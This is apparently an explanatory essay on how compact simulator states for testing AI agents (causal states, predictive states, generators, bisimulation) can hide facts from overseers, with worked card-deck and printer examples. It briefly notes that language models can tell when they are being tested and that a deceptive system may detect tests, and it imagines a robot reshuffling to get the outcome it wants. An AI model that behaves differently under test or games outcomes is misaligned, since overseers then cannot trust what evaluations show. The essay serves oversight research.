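# Why the most compressed environment state may be the least legible to overseers

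## Simulators for oversight and the state they keep

An AI agent is a program that acts on an environment, receives observations in return and chooses its next actions partly based on them. Agents may drive cars, move robot arms, or write messages and run commands on a computer. Before an agent is put to work, an overseer (the person or institution that must judge whether the agent, or a simulated test of it, is acceptable) will usually want to watch it act, often in a simulated environment. A simulator, also known as a world model, is a model that produces observations in response to actions, as a flight simulator tilts the horizon when a trainee pilot moves the stick. To do this for more than one step, it has to keep some record of the environment's current state. A smaller record lets the simulator run with less compute, but it may be of little use to an overseer who wants to know what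 happened in the test.

Simulators let developers test situations that are dangerous or rare in the real world. A real-world test of whether a robot will set plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor requires putting the robot near those hazards. Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that such trials can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people. Waymo (2026), whose driverless cars had by then covered nearly 200 million miles, built a simulator that can stage events too rare for any fleet to encounter often enough, such as a tornado or a loose elephant. Engineers can also use it to rerun a recorded drive with a different choice, such as to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.

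A test of this kind is of little use unless the agent behaves in it as it would outside. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that a language model can often tell from small artificial details that it is being tested, and the tester then no longer learns how it behaves in general. So a simulator has to accurately reproduce whatever reaches the agent, but not the rest of the world, and most of the theory starts from this difference.

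### What a simulator has to store

The interface is the set of actions an agent can take, the observations it can receive, and the probabilities that link them. For someone at a vending machine, it consists of the buttons, the things that drop into the tray and how often each button delivers each thing; the motors behind the panel are no part of it. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, give an exact version. Write $a$ for actions and $y$ for what the agent receives, and assume that later actions cannot affect earlier observations. The interface is then the collection of probabilities

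$$p(y_0,\dots,y_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_t)$$

for every sequence of actions and every length of run. The paper's title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer reads the signals leaving a brain in a vat and sends back plausible sensations, so that the brain cannot tell where it is. An agent is in much the same position. If two simulators have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, however capable it is.

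A simulator's state is the information it keeps from one step to the next. A few interfaces need no state, such as a simulated die, because each roll is independent of the rolls before it. But if a robot shuts a cup in a cupboard and opens the door a minute later, the cup should still be there. The robot's view of the closed door doesn't show whether the cup is inside, so the simulator has to keep the cup in its state. When two people put away a game of draughts for the night, the state is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is, and they can forget how the pieces got there.

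World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) uses "state" in a broader sense, to mean a complete description of the world at a given moment, including every object, position and velocity. A simulator's state only stands in for that description. It can be far smaller and need not have the same layout.

Much of a typical state consists of latent variables, which are quantities inside a model that nobody observes directly. For example, a cook using a camping stove cannot see how much gas is left in the canister and can only judge it by the flame. Someone who cannot observe a hidden state can still hold a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given what they have observed. A person who has lost their keys may assign a 70 per cent probability to the coat and 30 per cent to the car, then raise the car to 100 per cent after finding the coat pocket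 empty.

A simulator can also run on a belief state. It can store the odds of where the keys are instead of their actual location, and draw the result at random only when the agent looks. The definition that Rosas and colleagues use allows both designs, since the agent's observations have the same probabilities either way.

Statisticians call a summary of data a sufficient statistic if it loses nothing relevant to a stated question. To estimate how biased a coin is, one needs the number of heads and the number of tosses, but not the order of the results. Those two numbers aren't enough to tell whether the heads came in streaks. Whether a record is good enough therefore depends on the question, which someone has to choose.

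For a simulator the usual choice is what the agent will receive next. In the formal definition, a state $s_t$ has to satisfy

$$p(y_t \mid s_0,\dots,s_t,\; a_0,\dots,a_t,\; y_0,\dots,y_{t-1}) = p(y_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Once the current state and action are known, knowing more about the past doesn't improve the prediction. A second condition is that future actions can't influence earlier states. To run step by step, a simulator must also be able to compute its next state using only the current state and the latest action and observation.

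The full history of actions and observations always meets these conditions, but it is a poor design because it grows with every step. Rosas and colleagues liken it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything. The conditions do not include the overseer's own questions.

### From the agent's tool to the overseer's

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, built world models mainly for the agent to plan with or practise in. Engineers already used hand-made models to check aircraft controllers and self-driving cars in settings they knew well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of the idea that an overseer should have a world model of much wider scope, with a level of detail set by the overseer's concerns. It combines several earlier research agendas into a scheme with three parts. A world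 model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. Either result holds only so far as the world model is right.

The world model in this scheme is used in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give high assurance, because testers can miss a failure and a deceptive system may detect that it is being tested. Their requirements for the world model are still relevant to any simulator an overseer relies on. The model must describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification, and people must be able to audit the relevant parts of it or monitor them while the system runs.

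The paper also ranks ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, one step above having no world model. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that interpretability and accuracy may fundamentally trade off in models that have to cover human behaviour. To get around this, they suggest that the model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check every one. That keeps the model readable, though it presumably makes proofs harder to find.

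By then Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA described the programme's original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system made from scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

In November 2025 the programme abandoned its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the abilities such a team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive by default as frontier models improved. Dalrymple later became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and judges timely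 international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now puts cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the whole programme at £59 million and lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, on proofs for production software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's programme still includes world models, and its *Funded projects* describes teams tasked with defining languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write these models, specifications and proof certificates. Ammann wants the accompanying tools to keep the output of AI agents "legible enough to be reviewed thoroughly". The programme also supported Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, who studied another use of world models, as environments for testing agents, and asked how few resources such environments need.

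### Simulators now in use

Companies have built simulators to test their own systems. Google DeepMind's simulator for robots is Veo, a video generator, with further training on robot data. Given images from the robot's four cameras and a series of planned poses, it generates the images that would follow. Internally, the model compresses the video into learned vectors and works on those. The vectors are lists of numbers whose meaning no designer fixed in advance.

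Choromanski and colleagues checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a robot-control system and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then edited hazards into the scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. Both behaviours recurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props, which is fairly good evidence that a simulator of this type can find faults that matter. But each episode lasted only eight seconds, and in at least one, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A simulator with an explicit list of the objects on the table would be less likely to make that mistake.

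Waymo adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model also from Google DeepMind, to produce camera images and lidar points (distance readings from a laser scanner). Engineers can set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a change in ordinary language. But the state the network carries from one moment to the next is learned, as in Veo, and engineers see it only through the images and lidar points the network produces.

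Both systems are close to level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Physics-based simulators are easier to inspect because an overseer can look up the physical variables that make up their state, such as each object's position and velocity. Choromanski and colleagues give three reasons for not using them: someone has to make or collect a realistic model of every object, soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and getting the simulated images to match those from real cameras can take experts months.

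For language-model agents, the state is mostly text. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model simulates the environment for the model being tested. The auditor sends messages, invents tools, makes up the results those tools return, and can roll the conversation back to try something else. The state is mostly the conversation so far, which anyone can read. A third model scores the transcripts. Petri has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs has taken over its development.

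Other designs keep the record separate from the conversation. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the simulating model must read a structured session state before each step and may change only the entries that the state declares. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) writes out each test environment in a human-readable file and uses a language model as the simulator. An overseer may be able to read every line of such a record, but the simulator can still get the state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulators of this sort, cites earlier work in which language models predicted the results of running programs less accurately as the number of interdependent state changes grew.

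### The claim

Simulating an environment faithfully takes a lot of computing resources. Waymo finds long scenes harder to compute and uses a more efficient variant of its model for them, and *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the state of a realistic software environment may be too large to write faithfully into a single prompt. Designers therefore compress the state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compression made under finite computing resources. A compressed state may leave out what an overseer asks about, or hold it in a form the overseer cannot read. A state is legible if an overseer can use it to get correct answers to their questions with stated tools and effort. The smallest state that still reproduces everything the agent could observe may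 be the least legible.

A warehouse robot might have only one sensor, which reports whether something is blocking the aisle. A sack of grain and an unconscious person, if neither moves during the test, produce identical readings whatever the robot does. The smallest state the simulator can keep therefore records both as "blocked", and an overseer can't tell from it whether the robot pushed against a person. The simulator could also store which of the two it was without changing the robot's readings.

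This need not always happen. If an overseer asks only about what the agent could observe, the compressed state must preserve that information in some form. The people who scored the Veo videos mostly needed to see whether the robot had done its task, and images were enough for that. A smaller state can even be easier to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a more abstract state may make some safety specifications easier to express, though it may be less accurate, and few overseers would prefer a complete log to a good page of notes. A decoder that turns a compact state into something readable may also recover obscure information, but it cannot distinguish the sack from the person once the state has merged them. The simulators that companies use today may also keep far more state than their interfaces require, in which case a result about the smallest state would be a poor guide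 to them.

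## The smallest state that still predicts everything the agent could observe

If a simulator's state is meant to summarize what the agent has done and seen, there is an exact limit to how small it can get. Two pasts can share a state whenever they lead to the same forecasts. Physicists worked this out in the late 1980s for processes that nobody acts on, such as a dripping tap. Reinforcement-learning researchers reached nearly the same construction about a decade later, starting from agents and the experiments they can run.

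### Minimal sufficient statistics

The construction is a special case of an older one in statistics. Write $X$ for some data, $Y$ for whatever is in question and $T$ for a summary computed from $X$. In the version that Rosas and colleagues use, $T$ is sufficient if the rest of the data adds nothing to it:

$$I(X;Y\mid T)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits one learns about $Y$ from $X$, in this case when one already has $T$.

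Suppose that rain follows a north or an east wind on 20 per cent of days, a south wind on 50 per cent and a west wind on 80 per cent, and that temperature makes no difference. Someone who only wants to forecast tomorrow's rain doesn't need to record today's temperature, or whether a wind was north or east. They do need to distinguish south from west, so the smallest adequate record has three possible values: north or east, south, and west.

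That note is a minimal sufficient statistic, which means that it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. In general, we can construct one by putting two values $x$ and $x'$ in the same class exactly when $p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x')$ for every $y$, and recording only the class. The class is sufficient because all its members give the same forecast. It is minimal because a summary that mixed two classes would give one forecast where two are needed, so every sufficient summary has to distinguish the classes.

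### Causal states

For a simulator, the data are the history $h$, the list of all actions and observations so far, and the question is what the agent could observe from now on. That depends on what the agent does, so the forecast has to cover every possible sequence of future actions. Counting steps from the present, two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L\mid h,a_1,\dots,a_L)=p(y_1,\dots,y_L\mid h',a_1,\dots,a_L)$$

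for every number of steps $L$, every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations. A causal state is a class of equivalent histories.

A turnstile that opens on every second coin has infinitely many possible histories but only two causal states, one for an odd number of coins so far and one for an even number. The next coin will open it after one, three or 41 coins, but not after an even number.

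One can find the classes in stages, first grouping histories by their forecasts for the next observation, then splitting any group whose members have different forecasts for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. Two histories stay together only if their forecasts match for every length of future. The match must be exact, so histories whose forecasts differ only in the tenth decimal place belong to different classes.

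James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states in 1989 for processes without actions. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) later gave the main proofs in *Computational Mechanics*. The word "causal" can mislead because Shalizi and Crutchfield rely on what they call the weakest notion of cause available in mathematics, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. A causal state need not match any object or mechanism in the environment.

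### Why no other summary of the past is smaller

Causal states are sufficient almost by definition, since every history in a class gives the same forecasts. But a simulator also has to get from one state to the next without looking back at the history. By the rules of conditional probability, the forecast after one more action and observation is

$$p(y_2,\dots,y_L\mid h,a_1,y_1,a_2,\dots,a_L)=\frac{p(y_1,\dots,y_L\mid h,a_1,\dots,a_L)}{p(y_1\mid h,a_1)}.$$

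If $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent, the fraction has the same numerator and denominator for both, so the two histories remain equivalent after the same action and observation. The current causal state, the action and the observation therefore determine the next causal state.

To show that causal states are minimal, Shalizi and Crutchfield consider every possible way of grouping histories, a collection they call "Occam's pool", and look for the smallest grouping that predicts as well as the full history. No grouping can predict better than that. If a rival grouping predicts just as well, none of its groups can mix histories from two causal states, because the group's forecast would then average two different forecasts. That would raise the uncertainty about the future and make the rival predict worse than the full history. Each of the rival's groups therefore lies inside a single causal state,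 so anyone who has the rival's state can look up the causal state.

It follows that the rival has at least as many states and at least as much entropy, meaning the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the current state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the entropy of the causal states the statistical complexity of a process and interpret it as the amount of memory the process keeps about its past. If a rival has no more entropy than that, the lookup works in both directions, and the rival consists of the same states under other names, except on histories of probability zero.

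The theory determines which histories belong to the same state, but not how the states are labelled. This matters to an overseer because the label "state 17" satisfies the theory as well as one that a person would understand.

The proofs assume that the exact probabilities are known, time and observations are discrete, and the process's statistics don't change over time. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect that most of these conditions can be relaxed. They also point out that causal states are optimal for predicting futures of every length, which is the hardest prediction task. A simulator for a test of known, short duration could merge more histories than the theory allows.

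Causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form what Crutchfield's school calls an $\epsilon$-machine. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended the idea to processes with inputs. A transducer is a machine with a memory that takes in actions, gives out observations and updates its memory at each step. Their $\epsilon$-transducer is one whose memory states are the causal states. The entropy of these states depends on how the agent acts, so it is often simpler to count them.

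Rosas and colleagues give a different proof that the $\epsilon$-transducer is minimal, which is more useful to a designer who already has a simulator. They call a model predictive if its state contains no information about future observations beyond what the history already supplies. If the designer takes any predictive model of an interface and merges all the states that behave identically from then on, the result is always the $\epsilon$-transducer. They conclude that it contains all the information useful for prediction that an agent could ever learn about its environment through that interface.

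The restriction to predictive models is essential because a simulator may also store things the agent could not yet have found out, and some simulators that do so are smaller. Even the smallest predictive model can be large. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) describes processes that look almost random but contain faint long-range patterns. An optimal predictor has to store whatever those patterns require, even if they improve its forecasts only slightly. When a machine with hidden states generates the process, the causal states typically need unlimited memory, even though the past and future share a finite amount of information.

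### States made of forecasts

Unlike causal states, which are only labels, a predictive state representation stores forecasts. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed it in 2001. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) reformulated the theory around a single table.

The columns of the table are tests. A test is an experiment one could run, made up of a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow, and it succeeds if the agent takes those actions and gets exactly those observations. The rows are histories. Each cell holds $p(t\mid h)$, the probability that test $t$ succeeds after history $h$. The table is infinite in both directions, but the row for the empty history is enough to work out all the others, since

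$$p(t\mid h)=\frac{p(ht)}{p(h)},$$

where $ht$ is the long test that consists of $h$ followed by $t$.

The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns from which one can rebuild all the rest by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Singh and colleagues call the tests at the top of such a set of columns core tests. If the rank is $k$, the state is a list of $k$ numbers, the current probabilities of the core tests, written $p(Q\mid h)$. Every other test $t$ has a list of weights $m_t$, the same for all histories, such that

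$$p(t\mid h)=p(Q\mid h)^{\top}m_t.$$

This also gives the update rule. After action $a$ and observation $y$, the new probability of core test $q_i$ is

$$p(q_i\mid h\,a\,y)=\frac{p(a\,y\,q_i\mid h)}{p(a\,y\mid h)}=\frac{p(Q\mid h)^{\top}m_{ayq_i}}{p(Q\mid h)^{\top}m_{ay}}.$$

The numerator is the chance of observing $y$ and then passing the core test. The denominator is the chance of observing $y$ at all.

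A toy problem from Littman, Sutton and Singh shows the rule at work. A token starts on the rightmost of five squares in a row. The "float" action moves it left or right with equal probability (at an end of the row, it stays put instead of falling off) and always returns a 0. The "reset" action puts it back on the rightmost square and returns a 1 if it was already there, otherwise a 0. Five core tests are enough: reset at once and get a 1, or do so after one, two, three or four floats. At the start their probabilities are

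$$1,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.375,\quad 0.375.$$

After a float, each number moves one place to the left, since one of the planned floats has now happened. The new last number is a weighted sum of the old five:

$$0.0625(1)-0.0625(0.5)-0.75(0.5)+0.75(0.375)+0.375=0.3125.$$

A reset brings back the starting list. All the numbers in the state are ordinary probabilities, but two of the weights are negative. Negative weights let these models represent more systems than models with hidden states can. Singh and colleagues prove that the rank never exceeds the number of hidden states in a model that generates the table, and they cite a system of rank 3 that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce.

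Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when their rows in the table are identical. Each distinct row is a causal state, and a predictive state representation is a set of coordinates for it. Rosas and colleagues treat the two as one construction, which is fair in terms of information because one can compute either from the other, but they can differ greatly in size. In the token problem, every further float since the last reset gives a new row, so there are infinitely many causal states, but five numbers describe each of them. Singh and colleagues show that two numbers would be enough if one allowed formulas other than weighted sums. They also describe a ring of $k$ bits in which the agent sees one bit at a time and can rotate the ring or flip the visible bit. This ring takes $2^k$ core tests with weighted sums, but only $k+1$ if other formulas are allowed. "The smallest state"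 is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether to count states or numbers, and which formulas to allow.

An overseer would probably prefer the list of forecasts to the label. Each number is the probability of a named experiment's outcome, which the overseer can check by repeating the experiment. Herbert Jaeger's earlier observable operator models came in two versions, only one of which had interpretable numbers. For systems with actions, the interpretable version required all the tests to use the same sequence of actions, and Singh and colleagues give a system with just four hidden states that it cannot represent. Their core tests can use different action sequences, which removes the problem.

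### Learning the states from data

Everything so far assumes that the probabilities are known. Learning causal states from data requires estimating forecasts for many histories and deciding which forecasts are the same. With too little data, chance differences separate histories that belong in the same state, and small real differences go unnoticed. When the agent acts, the data must also include a wide enough range of actions after each kind of history, because an action nobody tried leaves part of the forecast unknown.

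Predictive state representations need core tests and weights. Hamilton, Fard and Pineau (2013), in *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States*, divide the methods for learning these representations into two families. One searches through combinations of tests for a core set, which gives an exact model but is infeasible for systems of even moderate size. The other estimates a space that contains the predictive states without identifying the core tests. Hamilton and colleagues speed up the second approach with random projections, which replace a long list of forecasts with a shorter list of random mixtures of them. This let them learn models for simulated robot navigation and for a problem in managing migratory birds that they could not otherwise have learned. But a random mixture of forecasts is no longer the probability of any particular experiment's outcome, so the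 representation loses much of what made it readable.

Learned models can also go wrong in ways the theory excludes. The usual "spectral" methods factorise a matrix of statistics estimated from the data, and with unlimited data they converge on the right answer. *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* (Downey, Hefny and Gordon, 2017) reports that with real data they have performed disappointingly on many problems, and that they can produce states that grow without limit or imply negative probabilities. Small errors push the model into states that never occurred in training, where its next predictions are even worse. Downey and colleagues got better results by starting with the spectral model and then adjusting it to reduce its prediction errors.

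### A deck of thirteen cards

Rosas and colleagues illustrate their theory with a robot that handles a deck of 13 cards. To make the counting definite, suppose six cards are red and seven are black, and the deck starts in random order. At each step the robot either moves the top card to the back or shuffles the deck, then sees the new top card's colour but not its suit or number.

The obvious simulator stores the order of the cards, and there are $13!=6{,}227{,}020{,}800$ of those. The robot only ever sees colours, and there are just

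$$\binom{13}{6}=1{,}716$$

ways to place six red cards among 13 positions. Each colour order covers $6!\times 7!=3{,}628{,}800$ card orders that the robot can never tell apart.

A predictive state has to describe what someone who has followed the robot from the start can expect to see. Once that observer has worked out the colour of every card, the state is one of the 1,716 colour orders, read from the current top card down. Before that, the state is the sequence of colours that have come up since the last shuffle. The observer doesn't need to see all 13 cards, because once all six red cards have appeared the rest must be black, and once all seven black cards have appeared the rest must be red. The partly known states are therefore the sequences with at most five reds and six blacks:

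$$\sum_{r=0}^{5}\sum_{b=0}^{6}\binom{r+b}{r}=\binom{13}{6}-1=1{,}715.$$

There is one such state before the first observation, two after one card and four after two, rising to 462 after eleven. The total is 1,715, one less than the number of colour orders. At first, all 1,716 orders are possible and form a single group. Whenever the next colour is in doubt, seeing it splits the remaining orders into those with a red card next and those with a black one. Each partly known state is the starting point of one split, and each split adds one group, so it takes 1,715 splits to separate all 1,716 orders.

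No two of these states are equivalent. If the robot keeps moving the top card to the back, the unseen cards come up first, each of uncertain colour, and then the cards it has already seen return in a known order. States that differ in the number of seen cards, or in their colours, therefore lead to different forecasts at some point. The observer needs $1{,}716+1{,}715=3{,}431$ predictive states in total.

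Rosas and colleagues give a rough figure of $13^2$, or 169. They track only how many red and how many black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which is enough until the cards start to repeat. A robot that has seen red and then black has the same counts as one that has seen black and then red, and the same forecasts for the next eleven moves. On the twelfth move the first card returns to the top, and it is red in one case and black in the other. A test of 13 steps or fewer ends before this can happen, so the counts would be enough. Correcting the figure to 3,431 hardly weakens their example, since that many states take 12 bits of memory and the card orders take 33.

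In the table of histories against tests, the deck has 3,431 distinct rows but a rank of only 1,716, because the row for a partly known state is the average of the rows for the colour orders that are still possible. The 1,716 colour sequences that could appear over the next 13 moves can serve as core tests. A simulator can also work with 1,716 states by drawing a colour order at random at every shuffle and then following it. It needs fewer states than the predictive model because it fixes the colours of cards before the robot has seen them.

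| What the simulator stores | Number of states | Correct observations for the robot | Position of the ace of hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the cards | 6,227,020,800 | Always | Yes |
| Predictive state | 3,431 | Always | No |
| Colour order, drawn at each shuffle | 1,716 | Always | No |
| Numbers of red and black cards seen | 56 | For up to 13 steps | No |

The states are fairly easy to read for an overseer who asks about colours. One can write any of the 3,431 states as 13 numbers, the chances that the top card will be red after one move, two moves and so on up to thirteen. A card's colour is certain if its number is 1 or 0 and uncertain otherwise.

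But the overseer may want to know where the ace of hearts is. Swapping it with any other red card leaves the robot's observations unchanged. Every history is therefore equally likely under either arrangement, and nothing computed from the history can favour one over the other. When the colour order is fully known, the ace is equally likely to be in any of the six red positions. When it is only partly known, each red card already seen has a one-in-six chance of being the ace, and each unseen card has a smaller chance. An overseer guessing the ace's position from any predictive state therefore has at most a one-in-six chance of being right. For a particular black card, the limit is one in seven.

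A complete log of the robot's actions and observations would not show where the ace is, because the ace's position never affected anything in the log. If the simulator ran on predictive states from the start, it never gave the ace a position. The state also omits some facts that are in the log. After a shuffle that turns up a red card, the state is the same whether the robot has shuffled once or a thousand times, so an overseer who suspects the robot of reshuffling until it gets the colour it wants would need to keep a separate count.

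## How much smaller a state can get, and what each reduction gives up

The deck of cards needs 3,431 predictive states, but only 1,716 if the simulator draws a colour order at each shuffle. Which state is "the most compressed" depends on what the state has to do and on whether one counts states or numbers. A designer can shrink the state by letting the simulator settle hidden facts before the agent could learn them, by using negative numbers where probabilities would normally go, or by leaving out the actions that one particular agent never takes. An overseer loses something different with each reduction, though the first can also make the state easier to read.

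### Generating instead of predicting

An ideal observer can always compute the current causal state, the class of histories that share the same forecasts, from the past alone. A simulator's state doesn't have to be computable this way. The simulator can generate hidden facts as it runs, provided that the observations keep the right probabilities, and researchers call such a model a generator. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), the exact requirement is that the forecasts implied by the hidden states, averaged over many runs with the same past, equal the ideal observer's forecast. The hidden state in a single run may imply a different forecast.

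*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) works through a standard example, a source with two hidden states, A and B. From A, the source always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal odds. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal odds. An office printer could behave this way. In state A, the paper tray is well stocked and every job prints, but half of the jobs leave the tray low. In state B, the tray is low and only half of the jobs print. When a job fails, someone refills the tray.

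To simulate the printer, a computer only has to remember whether the tray is low. Someone who sees just the 1s and 0s has a harder job. A 0 shows that the tray is now full, but the uncertainty returns with the next 1. Let $a_n$ be the probability that, after a refill, the next $n$ jobs all print and leave the printer in state A, and let $b_n$ be the same for state B. Then $a_0=1$, $b_0=0$ and

$$a_{n+1}=\tfrac12 a_n,\qquad b_{n+1}=\tfrac12 a_n+\tfrac12 b_n,$$

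which gives $a_n=1/2^n$ and $b_n=n/2^n$. There is one way to stay in A throughout and there are $n$ ways to end up in B, one for each job that could have left the tray low, and all of these are equally likely. After $n$ ones, the observer's belief that the tray is low is therefore

$$\frac{b_n}{a_n+b_n}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The chance that the next job fails is half that probability. It is 0 just after a refill, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching 1/2 without ever repeating. Each run length gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many causal states, one for each length.

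The memory they take up is still finite, because long runs are rare. Over a long period, the printer has produced exactly $n$ pages since the last failure for a fraction $(n+1)/2^{n+2}$ of the time. The entropy of the causal states is then

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{n+1}{2^{n+2}}\log_2\frac{n+1}{2^{n+2}}\approx 2.71\text{ bits}.$$

The generator spends half its time in each of its two states, so its state holds 1 bit of information. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* has a version with inputs, in which the agent's action affects the output but not how the hidden state changes. The figures are again 2.71 bits and 1 bit, so the gap also occurs in simulators that respond to an agent.

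The smaller model is also the more readable one here. An overseer can read from its state whether the tray is low, but can get only the odds from the predictive state. An overseer who also wants the odds can compute them from the generator. Rosas and colleagues prove that one can convert any simulator with a finite memory into one that has the same interface but stores beliefs about the original's hidden state and updates them by Bayes's rule, provided it starts with the right odds. The conversion doesn't work the other way, because a simulator that runs on beliefs never determines whether the tray is low.

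A generator's state can contain information that the past doesn't supply, which Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010) call "oracular" information in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*. For the printer, the average uncertainty about the next job is about 0.68 bits for someone who knows the whole past, but 0.5 bits for someone who can look in the tray. Crutchfield and colleagues argue that a generator's small size doesn't make it the more natural description, because a user without the oracular information has to track the odds, and that takes the full predictive memory. This concern is fair for a scientist who has only the data, but an overseer who can open the simulator has the oracular information, and will often want to know things that the agent could not.

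The warning matters more if nobody built the hidden state by hand. If an engineer wrote the two-state model after studying real paper trays, "low" means what it appears to mean. But a search program might have found the two-state machine by fitting a record of 1s and 0s. Many generators can produce the same observations, so that fit doesn't show that the machine's states correspond to anything in the printer.

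The gap between generating and predicting can be much wider than in this example. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols but uncountably many causal states. Each causal state is a set of probabilities for the three hidden states. According to *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022), this typically happens when the same observation can lead to two different hidden states, and the memory needed for prediction, measured in bits, then grows without limit.

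*Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) reports that no systematic method exists for finding the smallest generator of a process in general. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, solved the problem for sequences of two symbols in which only the latest symbol affects the next. The smallest generator for these sequences has one of three layouts, depending on the probabilities, and a generator that earlier researchers had proposed turned out not to be minimal. The smallest generator saves the most memory over a predictor when the sequence is almost patternless, because the predictor must still store the last symbol even though it barely affects the next. Which generator is smallest can also depend on how size is measured. Rosas and colleagues note that the model with the fewest states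 need not be the one with the least entropy, although the two coincide for predictive models.

### Merging states that behave alike

A designer usually starts with a working simulator and tries to shrink it. The standard method, bisimulation, merges states that behave identically from now on and leaves the simulator's interface unchanged. Two states belong in the same group if, for every action, they have the same probability of giving each observation and then moving to each group. The designer can find the groups by repeated splitting, as with causal states.

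Two states can be merged only if their observations and moves to the next state match jointly. Rosas and colleagues' definition is slightly too weak because it compares the two separately. Suppose that two states each show a green or a red light with equal odds, but one leads to a hazard after green and the other after red. The separate comparison would merge them, even though the agent could notice the difference.

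Bisimulation merges all card orders with the same colour order, which reduces the deck's 6.2 billion orders to 1,716 states. It can't reduce the 3,431 predictive states, because no two of them have the same forecasts. Yet 1,715 of them are redundant, since their forecasts are averages of the forecasts of complete colour orders. Bisimulation misses this redundancy because it merges only identical states. A looser rule that merges nearly identical states wouldn't remove the redundancy either, and it would distort what the agent observes.

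The canonical dimension of a simulator measures how much redundancy of this kind remains. Take the table of histories against tests, but give it a row for each of the simulator's $n$ states instead of each history. Each cell then holds the probability

$$p(y_0,\dots,y_t\mid a_0,\dots,a_t,\;s_0=k)$$

that the test succeeds from state $k$. The canonical dimension $d$ is the rank of this table, the fewest rows from which one can rebuild the rest as weighted sums. Tests of up to $n$ steps are enough to calculate it. If $d=n$, no ordinary simulator with the same interface has fewer states. The 1,716 colour orders pass this check, since each gives a different sequence of 13 colours with certainty, and so 1,716 is the true minimum for the deck.

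If $d$ is smaller than $n$, a smaller ordinary simulator may or may not exist. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that builds one directly, and some interfaces have no ordinary simulator with as few states as the interface's canonical dimension.

### Negative weights

A simple box shows how this can happen. Its setting consists of two bits, $x$ and $z$, and starts at (0,0). The agent may ask one yes-or-no question, either "is $x$ equal to 1?" or "is $z$ equal to 1?". The box answers truthfully, picks a new setting at random, announces both of its bits and waits for the next question. What happens after the answer doesn't depend on the old setting, so all the forecasts from a given setting follow from three numbers:

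| Setting $(x,z)$ | Some answer | "Yes" if asked about $x$ | "Yes" if asked about $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary simulator of the box needs four states. After each announcement it has to answer either question correctly with certainty, and any two settings differ on at least one question, so they can't share a state. But the table has a rank of only three, because in every column

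$$(1,1)=(1,0)+(0,1)-(0,0).$$

This works because the agent can ask only one question before the reset. If it could ask both, "yes to both" would have probability 1 from (1,1) and 0 from the other settings, so the equation would fail in that column and the rank would be four.

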